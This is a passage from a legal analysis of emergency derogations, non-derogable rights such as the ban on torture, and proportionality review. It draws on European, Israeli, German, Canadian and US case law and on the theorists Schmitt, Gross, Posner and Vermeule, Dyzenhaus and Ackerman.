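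The government also submitted figures for 1990, when 17 per cent of people held by the police for two days or less were charged, as were 39 per cent of those held for two to five days and about 67 per cent of the forty-five held for longer. In the longest detentions that led to charges, the decisive evidence emerged only near the end. This is reasonable evidence that long detention sometimes helped investigators, although the police presumably kept the strongest suspects longest. But the central issue in the case was the absence of a judge, and this evidence does not show that a judge could not have approved the extra days.

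Safeguards partly made up for this weakness. Detainees could apply for habeas corpus, an urgent court review of whether a detention is lawful. They could see a doctor, have a friend or relative told where they were, and see a lawyer after forty-eight hours. The right to a lawyer was enforceable, and a court could review any earlier refusal. Independent reviewers reported regularly on the legislation. Amnesty International and other organisations considered these protections negligible and pointed out that nobody had ever challenged an extension order in court, but the judges were satisfied that the protections existed and were important.

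In *Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights reached the opposite result. Turkish police arrested Zeki Aksoy in November 1992 on suspicion of helping the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, and held him for at least fourteen days. The law in the emergency region allowed up to thirty. He saw no judge, lawyer, doctor, relative or friend. His interrogators stripped him, tied his arms behind his back and hung him by them, which paralysed both arms for some time.

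The Court accepted that an emergency existed and that terrorism is hard to investigate. But Turkey gave no detailed reasons why this made it impracticable to involve a judge. It cited the size of the region and the PKK's foreign support, which the Court found insufficient to justify an exceptionally long detention that had left Aksoy "completely at the mercy of those holding him". The Court also observed that prompt access to a judge can expose or prevent torture, which is prohibited even in an emergency.

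*Mehmet Hasan Altan v. Turkey* (2018) raised a different problem, because courts had been involved throughout. Turkey declared an emergency on 20 July 2016, days after the attempted coup, and notified the Council of Europe the next day, according to LawEuro's *Derogation in time of emergency (Article 15)* (2019), a reprint of the Court's overview. The authorities then detained Altan, a well-known journalist, for more than a year on terrorism charges connected with the coup. In January 2018 Turkey's Constitutional Court found his detention unlawful, reasoning that the right to liberty would mean nothing if the authorities could hold people before trial without strong evidence of an offence. The trial court still refused to release him.

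The European Court of Human Rights agreed with the Constitutional Court. Its press release, *Judgment concerning the application by the journalist Mehmet Hasan Altan* (2018), records violations of the rights to liberty and freedom of expression, each by six votes to one. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the dissenting judge, Ergül, thought the gravity of the threat to Turkey's constitutional order justified the restrictions. The majority accepted that the coup attempt had created a genuine emergency but warned that an emergency must not become a pretext for limiting political debate.

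| Case | Detention | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brannigan and McBride* (1993) | Over 6 days and over 4 days without a judge | Habeas corpus, lawyer, doctor, notice to a friend or relative | No violation |
| *Aksoy* (1996) | At least 14 days without a judge | No lawyer, doctor or visitor, and no realistic access to a court | Violation |
| *Altan* (2018) | More than a year before trial | Access to courts, but the trial court ignored the Constitutional Court's ruling | Violations of liberty and expression |

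The length of detention mattered in the first two cases, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the other differences between them. Law and Pluralism records that the Court later rejected eleven days without a judge in *Nuray Şen v. Turkey* (2003), and the Court did so again in *Sadak*. The permissible maximum therefore seems to be not much longer than the seven days that British law allowed. But both later cases came from Turkey, so they do not settle whether Northern Ireland's safeguards could have made an eleven-day detention permissible.

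Altan's case turned mainly on the evidence against him. In later Turkish cases, the Court said more explicitly that the government had no derogating measure to rely on where the detention law had not changed during the emergency and still required facts that created a strong suspicion. A derogation excuses only the departures from normal law that the state has made. The Constitutional Court's ruling also helped Altan. Under the approach in the Belmarsh case, when the highest national court finds that a measure was not strictly required, the Strasbourg judges will disagree only if that court misapplied the law or reached a manifestly unreasonable conclusion.

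The reasons the government gave mattered considerably in all three cases. British ministers could cite several independent reviews of their detention powers, while Turkey offered the judges in *Aksoy* only general statements about terrorism. A government facing an unprecedented danger cannot show how well its measures have worked in the past, but it can commission an independent review, explain why a gentler measure would be inadequate and provide safeguards for the people it restricts.

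*Brannigan* also allows a government to derogate before it has finished assessing the alternatives. The applicants called the derogation premature because ministers admitted they were still looking for a way to involve judges. The Court accepted that Article 15 does not permit a state to suspend rights while it decides whether it needs to, but found that ministers had already concluded that they needed the power. It considered their continued search for a less restrictive alternative part of acting proportionately.

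### Proclaiming, notifying and ending a derogation

The procedural conditions on derogation make it harder for a government to suspend rights secretly, to change its reasons later or to keep its powers after the crisis. The requirement to proclaim an emergency addresses secrecy, and Principle 43 adds that national law must set out the procedure before any emergency arises, so that ministers cannot write rules to suit themselves during one. A proclamation can be quite informal in practice. Brannigan and McBride argued that the United Kingdom had never officially proclaimed an emergency, as the Covenant requires, but the European Court of Human Rights considered the Home Secretary's formal statement to the House of Commons sufficient.

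Notification puts a government's reasons on record so that others can check them. Under Principle 45, the notice should identify the suspended provisions and explain why they were suspended, including the facts that led to the emergency. It should also include the relevant laws, the date the emergency began, how long the government expects it to last, and the likely effect on people's rights. The Human Rights Committee also expects a new notice whenever a state extends the emergency or takes further measures. If a government claims to be fighting terrorism and then uses its powers against striking workers, other states and the courts can compare its conduct with its notice.

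A state must give notice of a derogation promptly, but not necessarily in advance. According to the guide to Article 15, the Strasbourg bodies accepted a delay of twelve days in *Lawless* but rejected delays of three and four months in two other cases. They are less strict about what the notice contains. Turkey did not specify in its 2016 notice which articles it was suspending, and the Court accepted the notice because neither side had objected.

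A state that does not give notice of a derogation risks losing the benefit of it. Article 15 does not apply without an official and public notice, and under Principle 47 a state that fails to notify immediately may lose defences it would otherwise have under the Covenant. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has treated Ecuador's failure to notify as a separate violation of the American Convention. The Human Rights Committee monitors emergencies whether or not the state has sent a notice.

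When the derogation ends, Principles 49 and 50 require the state to inform the other parties on the same day and restore all rights in full. It must also review the lasting consequences of its measures, correct injustices and compensate the people who suffered them. Letting emergency powers expire is not enough, because it does not reverse what the government did with them. During Turkey's emergency of 2016 to 2018, for example, the government used decrees to dismiss 125,678 public employees, close more than 4,000 organisations and make about 1,000 permanent amendments to national law.

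Formally ending a state of emergency can also change very little. In November 2014 the Nigerian parliament did not renew the state of emergency in three states where the army was fighting Boko Haram, an Islamist armed group. A US State Department report found that the lapse had little or no effect on daily operations there.

### How states behave in practice

In 2025, the International Law Association's Committee on Human Rights in Times of Emergency published its final report, which covers three decades of emergencies. In the constitutional database the committee used, 166 of 180 constitutions contained an emergency clause in 2021, and 123 allowed constitutional rights to be suspended. These clauses very rarely refer to human rights treaties, and some set no substantive limits on what a government may suspend. A measure can therefore comply with a national constitution and still violate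 the Covenant.

The Association found that states declare many more emergencies domestically than they report to international bodies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 107 states declared an emergency domestically but only 31 notified an international body. The other 76 did not necessarily break their obligations, because a state that stays within the ordinary limitation clauses has nothing to notify. Still, other governments and treaty bodies receive no formal notice of most emergencies.

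A third group of states takes exceptional measures without declaring an emergency. Russia neither declared an emergency nor derogated from the European Convention during the Second Chechen War, which it described as an anti-terrorist operation. Governments also create undeclared emergencies when they write emergency powers into ordinary law.

### How much difference a derogation makes

The International Law Association found that in human rights case law the line between derogation and ordinary proportionality is "not clear-cut but rather blurred", although in theory a derogation should give a government more room to restrict rights than it has in normal times. Judges treat an emergency as relevant context even if the state has not derogated, so a curfew that would fail the ordinary test on a quiet evening can pass it during a riot. They also apply requirements from the derogation clauses,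 such as a limit on duration, when they use the ordinary test.

Formal derogation has not always led courts to be lenient either. Neither the Human Rights Committee nor the Inter-American Court has ever found an emergency measure justified under a derogation clause. The European Court of Human Rights has been more lenient, but the Association sees a stricter approach in that court's recent judgments.

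The British detention cases are the best evidence that derogation can still decide a case. The shortest detention in *Brogan* was twenty-five minutes shorter than McBride's in *Brannigan*, and the police used the same statute. The Court found a violation only in *Brogan*, and the main legal difference was the derogation in force in *Brannigan*. The derogation mattered because the right to appear promptly before a judge has no limitation clause. The rights to movement and assembly do have one, so a government can usually make the same necessity argument with or without a derogation.

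Even a right without a limitation clause can sometimes be interpreted flexibly. In *Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights interpreted the right to liberty in the light of the laws of war, and so allowed the internment of prisoners of war and dangerous civilians during an international armed conflict without a derogation. Because that reasoning depends on a separate body of law that permits the detention, it would not help a government that wanted to intern people in peacetime to prevent a technological disaster.

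### Covid-19 and the case for derogating openly

Governments made different choices about derogation during the COVID-19 pandemic. Belgium considered its restrictions on assembly, movement and education justified under the ordinary limitation clauses, and did not derogate. Lithuania considered derogating for its measures of March to June 2020 but decided that protecting health was sufficient justification. Of the ten states that derogated from the American Convention, only Chile, Ecuador, Guatemala and Peru also notified the UN under the Covenant.

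The severity of a state's restrictions does not explain whether it derogated. The International Law Association found that many states with drastic measures did not derogate, while a few with milder ones did. In one study of derogations from the Covenant, only 15 of 22 states described the measures they had taken. Notices of derogation gave slightly more detail than in earlier crises, but governments often sent them weeks or months after declaring the emergency.

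Supporters of derogation consider it the more honest course because a government that derogates admits that it is doing something exceptional and should eventually stop. The restrictions of 2020 were unprecedented in peacetime democracies, which supports Wallace's worry that courts will come to treat severe measures as normal. International bodies can also monitor derogations more easily, which the Association suggests may be the most important advantage.

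Opponents of derogation worry that talk of an emergency makes the public and judges more willing to accept excessive measures. Parliaments and courts may rally behind the government when they should be checking it. The Human Rights Committee preferred states to deal with the pandemic through ordinary limitations on rights where they could. A pandemic also fades gradually, and a proportionality test can become stricter as infections fall, whereas a derogation is either in force or not. A vague notice of derogation also makes a government look open while giving people little information.

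Whether a government should derogate depends on the measure. For a temporary ban on large gatherings, the ordinary limitation clauses already require the government to prove necessity, and Principle 53 rules out derogation if those clauses are adequate. The case for derogation is much stronger when a government does something that no limitation clause permits. In March 2020 France, which did not derogate, extended pre-trial detention automatically, without a judge deciding each case. By filing a notice of derogation, France would at least have acknowledged that it was suspending judicial control of detention.

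The International Law Association recommends that governments assess their planned measures before choosing between derogation and ordinary limitations, consult parliament and independent bodies, and explain the choice in a public report. Under this approach, a government that relied on ordinary limitations would have to disclose much of what a good notice of derogation contains.

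## Rights that no emergency can override

A government can proclaim an emergency properly, notify the other parties and prove that its measures are strictly required, and still break the Covenant. Article 4(2) names seven articles from which no state may derogate. They protect:

- life (Article 6)
- freedom from torture, from cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and from medical or scientific experiments without consent (Article 7)
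- freedom from slavery and servitude (Article 8)
- freedom from imprisonment for failing to fulfil a contract (Article 11)
- freedom from retroactive criminal punishment (Article 15)
- recognition as a person before the law (Article 16)
- freedom of thought, conscience and religion (Article 18)

A state that has joined the Second Optional Protocol, which abolishes the death penalty, cannot bring executions back in an emergency either.

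### Why these rights are on the list

The Human Rights Committee gives two reasons for the list. The rights to life and to freedom from torture are there partly because they are *peremptory norms*, rules of international law so basic that no state may depart from them, even by treaty. Other rights are there because a state could never need to suspend them. The Committee's examples are Article 11, which bans jailing people because they cannot pay their debts, and Article 18, which protects freedom of belief. Violating either right would not help a government fight off an invasion, for instance.

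The Committee does not say which of these two reasons applies to each remaining article. The Siracusa Principles treat the bans on slavery and retroactive punishment as part of customary international law, which binds even states outside the Covenant. Recognition as a person before the law is presumably on the list because someone without it could not claim any other right.

The right to life is non-derogable but, unlike freedom from torture, not absolute. The Covenant prohibits only "arbitrary" killing, so a police officer may shoot a gunman who is about to kill someone.

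### What the Human Rights Committee adds

The Committee holds that some protections outside Article 4(2) must also survive every emergency, including some that come from general international law. A state must treat prisoners humanely, and it may not take hostages, abduct people or detain them in secret. Even when it derogates from freedom of movement, it may not forcibly expel people from their homes without grounds that international law permits. Such expulsion is a crime against humanity, and the Committee reasons that an emergency cannot excuse a government for conduct that would make its officials criminally liable.

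An emergency also cannot override the core of a fair trial. The laws of war guarantee parts of it even during armed conflict, so the UN Human Rights Committee sees no justification for suspending them in a lesser crisis. Only a court may convict someone of a crime, and it must presume the defendant innocent. If the defendant faces the death penalty, the trial must meet all the requirements of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, because the right to life is non-derogable.

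Detainees also keep the right to ask a court to decide without delay whether their detention is lawful. The Committee protects this right because it safeguards other rights. Officials can torture or kill a prisoner much more easily if no judge can ask where he is. Habeas corpus, which remained available in *Brannigan*, is one form of this right. The right to appear promptly before a judge is separate, because it obliges the authorities to act even if the detainee does nothing.

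A government could object that the treaty's drafters chose seven articles that cannot be suspended, and that the Committee has no power to add to them. This objection has some force because states agreed to the list, not to the general comment. It is weakest when applied to court review of detention, because some of the listed rights would be very hard to enforce without that review.

Under Principle 70 of the Siracusa Principles, officials must record every arrest and place of detention. They may not hold anyone in isolation from family, friends and lawyers for longer than a few days, with three to seven given as a suggested range. They also may not detain anyone indefinitely, with or without charge. The Belmarsh detentions would have broken this last rule regardless of whether the emergency required them. Under Principle 60, the ordinary courts must keep their power to hear complaints about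 non-derogable rights.

Under Principle 58, states may not derogate from the listed rights "even for the asserted purpose of preserving the life of the nation". This follows from Article 4, which allows derogation only when the life of the nation is threatened and excludes these rights from derogation even then.

### A threat of torture to find a child

*Gäfgen v. Germany*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2010, began with a kidnapping in Frankfurt. On 27 September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, lured an eleven-year-old boy into his flat, suffocated him and demanded a million euros from the boy's parents. Police watched Gäfgen collect the ransom three days later and arrested him that afternoon. He told them that other people were holding the boy in a hut by a lake.

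Early the next morning Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, ordered a detective to threaten Gäfgen with considerable pain. If the threat failed, a specially trained officer was to inflict the pain under medical supervision. Daschner's heads of department had resisted the order several times and proposed further questioning and a meeting with the boy's family instead. After about ten minutes of threats, Gäfgen told the detective where the body was. Daschner wrote a note for the police file the same day, admitting the order and explaining that he had wanted to save the boy's life.

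The Strasbourg judges accepted that explanation but held that it made no legal difference. The ban on ill-treatment applies whatever the suspect has done and whatever the officials' motives, and it does not allow a "balancing of interests". The judges classified the threat as inhuman treatment rather than torture, but Article 3 of the European Convention prohibits both absolutely.

The German government argued that it also had a duty to protect life, in this case by prosecuting a murderer. The European Court of Human Rights agreed that states have this duty but held that it does not require them to violate an absolute prohibition. A state must therefore do everything it lawfully can to save a kidnapped child, but it may not use torture.

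The legal scholar Steven Greer, quoted by Strasbourg Observers, accused the Court of "legal fetishism", arguing that a flawed interpretation of a fundamental norm had led to a substantive injustice. Many people will share his intuition, because the boy had rights too and Gäfgen had put him in danger. But Daschner's threat could not have saved the boy. Daschner thought he might still be alive, but he had been dead for four days. A rule that let the police threaten suspects whenever they honestly believed a life was at stake would have permitted this threat. This only partly answers Greer, because in another case the child could be alive and the threat could work. The absolute rule may then lead to a death, and the Court accepted this.

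The Court also examined how Germany had dealt with the officers. A Frankfurt court had convicted both men but only cautioned them and imposed suspended fines of sixty daily payments of €60 for the detective and ninety of €120 for Daschner. Daschner later became chief of another police authority. The Strasbourg Court called the fines "almost token" and too light to deter others. It distinguished the case from ones in which officers commit brutal acts and then hide them, so good motives could still reduce the punishment somewhat.

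Gäfgen lost his other complaint, that his trial was unfair because the German court admitted the body and other evidence that the police found through the threat. The Strasbourg judges considered the trial fair because the conviction rested on a fresh confession he had made in court. Strasbourg Observers reports that some commentators, and some of the judges, saw this as a "chink in the armour" of the absolute ban. Police have more reason to threaten suspects if they can use the evidence this produces. The majority acknowledged this incentive but held that a court must exclude such evidence only if it affects the conviction or the sentence.

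### Shooting down a hijacked airliner

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft and circled Frankfurt's banking district, threatening to crash into the European Central Bank. He was confused and acting alone, and he landed without resisting arrest. The German parliament had this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind when it passed an Aviation Security Act in 2005. The Act allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop them.

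The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared void the German state's power to shoot down a hijacked plane. The right to life is not absolute in Germany, because the constitution, the Basic Law, lets parliament limit it by statute. But the Basic Law also makes human dignity inviolable, which the court interprets as forbidding the state to treat a person as a mere object. The passengers on a hijacked plane have done nothing wrong and cannot escape. By killing them, the state would be using their deaths as a means to save others.

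The Federal Constitutional Court considered and rejected several arguments for the power:

- *Passengers accept the risk when they board.* The judges called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- *The passengers have become part of the weapon.* The judges replied that this treats human beings as parts of a thing.
- *The passengers are doomed anyway.* The judges held that dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live.
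- *The state must protect the people on the ground.* The judges agreed, but held that it may use only means that the constitution allows.

The argument that the passengers are doomed is the hardest to answer. If they are, obeying the rule gives them a few more minutes, and thousands of people on the ground may die. The judges added that officials could rarely be sure the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association had told them that fighter crews get only vague information about events on board, even in perfect weather, and that a minister would probably give the order too early. This is a good practical reason against the power. It would no longer apply if officials were certain, but the ruling would still stand because it rests mainly on dignity.

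The court saw no such problem if only the attackers were on board. They could save themselves at any moment by giving up their plan, and holding them responsible for the attack treats them as people who make choices. The judges then applied an ordinary proportionality test, weighing the attackers' lives against the lives they threatened, and found the power proportionate. They struck it down in this case too, but only because the federal parliament had no authority to enact it.

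The judges did not decide how criminal law should treat someone who gave or carried out the order anyway. They also did not decide whether people might have a duty to sacrifice their lives to stop an attack aimed at destroying the state and its legal order, because the Aviation Security Act did not deal with such attacks.

### An excuse for the interrogator, but no power for the state

In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), the Supreme Court of Israel considered methods that the General Security Service, the domestic intelligence agency, used on terrorism suspects. Interrogators shook suspects so that their heads swung violently, and one man died after they shook him. They also tied suspects for hours to a low, tilted chair with a sack over their heads and loud music playing, made them crouch on the tips of their toes, and kept them awake. The government defended the methods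 as a last resort that had prevented murderous attacks. Terrorist attacks killed 121 people and injured 707 between January 1996 and May 1998.

The court's president, Aharon Barak, described the prohibitions on torture and on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment as absolute, allowing no exceptions or balancing. But the nine judges decided the case on the narrower ground that no statute authorised the methods.

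The government tried to base its authority on the criminal law's *necessity defence*, which excuses a person who does something immediately necessary to save someone from serious harm when there is no alternative. It argued that if the law excuses an interrogator who hurts a suspect to find a ticking bomb, his superiors may also tell him in advance when to do it.

The Supreme Court of Israel was willing to assume that an interrogator on trial could use the necessity defence, even if the bomb was set to explode days or weeks later, provided that the danger was certain to materialise and nothing else could prevent it. But the judges held that the defence could not justify standing instructions, because it exists for a person who improvises in response to an unforeseen event. Excusing someone from punishment also does not give the state permission to infringe a right.

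The judges left it to parliament to decide whether to authorise physical methods, as long as the law served a proper purpose and went no further than necessary. This is hard to reconcile with an absolute ban, under which no such law could be compatible with Israel's treaty obligations. Justice Kedmi agreed that the methods were illegal but proposed suspending the judgment for a year, so that the state would not be "helpless" in a ticking-bomb case.

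Israel's later experience suggests that the necessity defence can turn from an excuse into something close to a power. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that parliament passed a statute on the agency after the judgment but left out the earlier drafts' provision on interrogation methods. The Attorney General instead issued guidelines on the defence, which Lawfare says encouraged the agency to write its own procedure for consulting superiors before using "special methods".

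The Supreme Court of Israel considered this system in *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018). In September 2012, interrogators had used "special means" on a man they suspected of knowing about a Hamas arms cache and a planned attack. He alleged that they beat him, forced him into painful positions and shook him until he lost consciousness. The interrogators admitted using special means but denied much of his account. The judges upheld the decision not to open a criminal investigation because they found that the threat had been concrete and the response proportionate. They saw no conflict between the guidelines and the 1999 judgment. Lawfare's *Back to the ‘Ticking Bomb’ Doctrine* describes a similar ruling, *Abu Ghosh*, in which consulting superiors during the interrogation did not rule out the defence.

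The petitioners in *Tbeish* argued that the consultation procedure amounted to the advance authorisation that the court had banned in 1999. Their argument seems stronger, because an interrogator who follows a written procedure and consults senior officers is hardly improvising. According to Firstpost, the UN Committee against Torture complained in its *Concluding observations on the 6th periodic report of Israel* (2025) that Israel has no separate crime of torture and that officials can escape responsibility by pleading necessity.

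### Whether the number of lives matters

The ban on torture applies regardless of how many lives are at stake. In *Gäfgen v. Germany*, the European Court of Human Rights held that no state may derogate from the ban even when the life of the nation is in danger, which rules out an exception for disasters on a national scale. Anyone who argues for an exception to save a million lives is therefore proposing a change in the law.

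The number of lives at stake does matter to some related questions. It is relevant when the state uses force against the attackers themselves, because proportionality then applies. It may also affect what happens to an official who breaks the rule, because a court can consider what he was trying to prevent when deciding whether to excuse him or how severely to punish him.

The possible exception that the German judges left open depends on the purpose of an attack, not on the number of deaths. It might cover an attack by a terrorist group trying to overthrow the constitution. It would not obviously cover an accident or a new disease that killed half the population, since nobody would be attacking the legal order.

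The absolute rules, however, prohibit only a few methods, such as torture and slavery. Closing a laboratory, banning a line of research or quarantining a city does not involve these methods. The balancing tests for ordinary rights govern most measures of this kind, so whether they are justified depends partly on the size of the danger.

### Can law bind a state that faces destruction?

Some legal theorists doubt that any rule can hold if obeying it would destroy the state. The best-known version of this argument comes from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign in *Political Theology* (1922) as whoever decides on the exception. On this view, nobody can foresee what form a mortal threat will take, so no legislature can specify what survival will require. Legal rules also need a functioning state to apply them, so a state that let itself be destroyed to keep a rule would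 lose the rule too. Someone must therefore have the power to set the law aside, and the law cannot control how that person uses that power.

A legislature has to predict a threat to specify the right response, but it can rule out torture without predicting the threat, so the objection about foresight only slightly weakens the case for absolute prohibitions. Governments already have flexibility over most other rights through derogation. The objection about survival applies only if a state cannot survive without doing one of the few things that Article 4(2) forbids. That is conceivable, but the governments in the German and Israeli cases were trying to prevent murders and bombings, not the collapse of the state.

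Schmitt's conclusion also sets no limit on emergency power, because the person who declares the exception is the person it frees from the law. In 1934, Schmitt defended Hitler's murders of political rivals as an exercise of justice. Under the Siracusa Principles, by contrast, derogation "is not exercised in a legal vacuum" (Principle 61), and the rule of law must prevail throughout an emergency (Principle 64).

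Even so, an official may believe that only a forbidden act can prevent a catastrophe. Legal scholars disagree about how the law should treat that official, and about who should control emergency powers in general.

Oren Gross proposes that officials should break the law openly and then ask the public to forgive them. *Chaos and Rules* (2003) predicts that officials in a grave crisis will sometimes do what the law forbids. If judges stretch the law to approve their conduct, the precedent will weaken rights after the crisis ends. Gross would therefore keep the prohibition and require officials who violate it to admit what they did. The public could then punish them or ratify their conduct, for example through an acquittal, a pardon or a law protecting them from liability. Because officials could not be sure of forgiveness, they would break the law only when convinced they had to.

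Daschner behaved much as Gross recommends. He recorded his order, stood trial, and was convicted but hardly punished. But the European Court of Human Rights then held that this leniency was part of Germany's failure to give Gäfgen adequate redress, so a country cannot forgive its officials at the expense of the victim's treaty rights. A deeper problem with relying on the public is that frightened people may forgive too easily, especially when the victims are foreigners or members of an unpopular minority. If officials come to expect forgiveness, the uncertainty that was supposed to restrain them disappears, as the Israeli guidelines suggest.

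In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that judges should defer to the government in emergencies. They hold that security and liberty compete, so a sensible government reduces liberty when the threat grows. They argue that the executive has better information than judges and can act faster, and they see no good evidence that panic or prejudice makes governments systematically worse at striking the balance in emergencies than at other times. If judges are no better at it, their intervention will do more harm than good. On this view, the law should regulate coercive interrogation, not prohibit it completely.

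The argument that judges lack the government's information is much stronger for some questions than for others. A judge may be poorly placed to estimate the risk of a bombing, but needs no secret intelligence to see that the police may not hang a suspect by his arms, as they did in *Aksoy*. Governments also have a lasting incentive to undervalue the liberty of people who cannot vote, such as the foreigners detained in Belmarsh. Even if this bias is no worse in an emergency, it is still a reason for judges to check what the government does.

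In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), David Dyzenhaus argues that legality must hold throughout an emergency. He says a government that claims legal authority must also accept the principles that come with it, such as giving reasons and allowing review, and cannot create a "black hole" where no law applies. He considers a "grey hole" even worse, because the detainee receives some legal procedure but no real protection, while the government appears to obey the law. He thinks better institutions can reconcile review with secrecy, citing tribunals like the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC) in the Belmarsh case.

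Vermeule replied in 2009 that grey holes are unavoidable because laws depend on flexible words such as "reasonable", which judges will read generously when they fear being wrong about a threat. *Tbeish* lends this some support, since nobody faced a criminal investigation even though a doctor examined the suspect, an inspector questioned the interrogators and the country's highest court heard the case. An absolute ban gives judges less room for such readings, although they must still decide what counts as torture or inhuman treatment.

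**Bruce Ackerman** relies more on legislatures than on courts. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he assumes that another major terrorist attack will create an overwhelming demand for action, and that judges will be too slow or too deferential to control the response. He would let the executive act alone for a week or two. The emergency would then end unless a majority of the legislature voted to continue it for about two months. Further two-month extensions would need 60, then 70, then 80 per cent of the votes, so a shrinking minority could end the emergency. The government could detain suspects on less evidence than the criminal law normally requires, but it could not torture them, and it would have to compensate innocent detainees. South Africa's constitution has a milder version of the rising vote thresholds: the first extension needs a simple majority and later ones need 60 per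 cent.

Rising majorities would be a stronger check than the sunset clauses that legislatures have often renewed. But they may fail when fear is greatest, which is when people most need protection. The United States Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1, about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Ackerman's scheme also mainly controls how long an emergency lasts, so it would do little for an innocent person whom the police detained in the first week. That person would still depend on the rights in Article 4(2) and on a judge with the power to enforce them.

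## The proportionality test in constitutional courts

Constitutional courts in many countries use the *proportionality test* to judge restrictions on rights that are not absolute. The test is a sequence of questions about a measure's aim, suitability, necessity, and balance of benefits and harms.

### The four stages

*Proportionality* (Möller 2012) explains the proportionality test with the example of a city that bans a demonstration because officials expect counter-demonstrators to attack the marchers.

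A court first asks whether the measure has a *legitimate aim*, such as protecting people from violence. Möller thinks judges should ask whether any legitimate interest could justify the measure, and ignore officials' private motives. Canadian courts instead look for the objective the legislature had when it passed the law, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, so a government there cannot defend the law with an objective it came up with later.

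*Suitability* requires the measure to advance its aim at least a little. The city passes if keeping the marchers at home would reduce the violence even slightly. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy gives a rare example of a measure that failed this test in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*. A German law required people who wanted to hunt only with falcons to pass a shooting test, and the Federal Constitutional Court found that this did nothing for the proper practice of falconry.

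Under *necessity*, judges look for a less restrictive measure that would work as well. A ban on a march to protect the marchers fails if extra police could protect them equally well. Germany once banned Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses made of puffed rice because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. The country's constitutional court struck down the ban because a label would have protected shoppers just as effectively.

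If no milder measure would achieve the aim, judges move on to *balancing*, also called proportionality in the narrow sense. They ask whether the protection gained justifies the loss of liberty. A court might uphold a ban on one march on a day when serious violence is likely. It would not uphold a year-long ban on all marches to prevent a few scuffles, even if nothing milder would prevent every scuffle.

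### From a Bavarian pharmacy to *Oakes*

The test originated in Prussian administrative law. Möller dates its arrival in constitutional rights law to the German court's *Pharmacy* judgment of 1958. Bavaria had refused a man permission to open a pharmacy because the area already had enough. It feared that too much competition would drive struggling pharmacists to sell drugs carelessly. The judges looked at countries where pharmacists could open shops freely, such as Switzerland, and saw no sign that public health had suffered. They held that the state could keep qualified people out of a profession in this way only to avert serious dangers that were demonstrable or highly probable.

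Canada adopted a similar test after it enacted its Charter of Rights and Freedoms in 1982. Section 1 of the Charter allows limits on rights only if they are "reasonable" and the government can "demonstrably" justify them. The leading case, *R v Oakes*, began in 1981, when police in London, Ontario, found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and $619.45 in cash, according to LawNow. Under the Narcotic Control Act, a court that found him in possession of the drug had to convict him of trafficking unless he could prove that he did not intend to sell it.

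The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case information* records that the court declared this provision of no force on 28 February 1986. The provision breached the presumption of innocence, and the government could not justify the breach because it is irrational to infer that someone with a very small quantity of a drug means to sell it. Chief Justice Brian Dickson wrote the majority judgment, and Choudhry's *So What Is the Real Legacy of Oakes?* describes him and the case as inextricably tied together in Canadian constitutional thought.

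Under the *Oakes* test, the government must prove on the balance of probabilities that its objective is "pressing and substantial". It must then show that the measure is rationally connected to the objective, minimally impairs the right, and strikes a proportionate balance between its good and bad effects. In Simon Fraser University's summary of the last requirement, a measure with more severe effects needs a more important objective.

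German and Canadian judges handle necessity differently. Extra police at a demonstration cost money and might protect the marchers slightly less well than a ban would. A German court would therefore tend to accept that the ban was necessary, then consider at the balancing stage whether the saving justified it. Canadian judges ask at the necessity stage whether the alternative would achieve the objective "in a real and substantial manner", even if not to exactly the same extent. Möller prefers the German order because it keeps the questions apart, but he thinks it matters more that judges compare all the realistic options at some stage.

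Courts in Israel and South Africa also use the test, and South Africa's constitution has a limitation clause much like Canada's. According to *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* (Petersen, 2020), Alexy's version has been especially influential in Latin America.

### American strict scrutiny

American courts take a more categorical approach. Ponomarenko, in *On the Limits of Proportionality*, explains that they build a right's limits into its definition, whereas a court that uses proportionality first finds an infringement and then asks whether the government can justify it. How closely American judges examine a law depends largely on the type of case. Ordinary economic regulation need only be rationally related to a legitimate interest. If a law restricts speech because of its content, or classifies people by race, judges apply *strict scrutiny*. The government must then prove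 that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which normally means that no less restrictive alternative would be as effective. The American tests have no separate final stage at which judges weigh the law's benefit against its burden.

The legal scholar Adam Winkler found that about 30 per cent of the laws that federal courts reviewed under strict scrutiny from 1990 to 2003 survived, although the test has a reputation for striking down almost every law. Strict scrutiny has also failed to protect people in an emergency. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court said it would apply "the most rigid scrutiny" to racial restrictions, then relied largely on the word of the military to uphold an order that excluded Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

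In *Proportionality as a Standard of Rights Review*, an essay on the blog Law and Other Things, the constitutional scholar Madhav Khosla saw signs in Justice Stephen Breyer's opinions that proportionality was gaining ground in the United States. It has made little progress there since. In 2022, the majority in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, a gun case, expressly rejected balancing.

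Preventing a catastrophe would be a compelling interest, so an American government would mostly have to defend how it tailored the restriction and the evidence for it. The size of the disaster would formally affect the outcome less than it does under proportionality, where judges weigh it directly at the last stage.

### Where predictions enter

A government needs little evidence to establish a legitimate aim, because nobody disputes that it is allowed to protect lives. At each later stage of the test, the judges rely on a prediction.

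To assess suitability, judges must predict whether the measure will work. A curfew meant to slow an epidemic could speed it up if people crowd into shops before it begins. Canadian judges require the government to show only that it is "reasonable to suppose" that the limit may further the goal.

The necessity test requires predicting how well both the measure and each milder alternative would work. In *RJR-MacDonald v. Canada* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a near-total ban on tobacco advertising. The government had not shown that a partial ban would work less well, and it had withheld its own documents on the alternatives. Parliament then passed a narrower law, which the court upheld in 2007.

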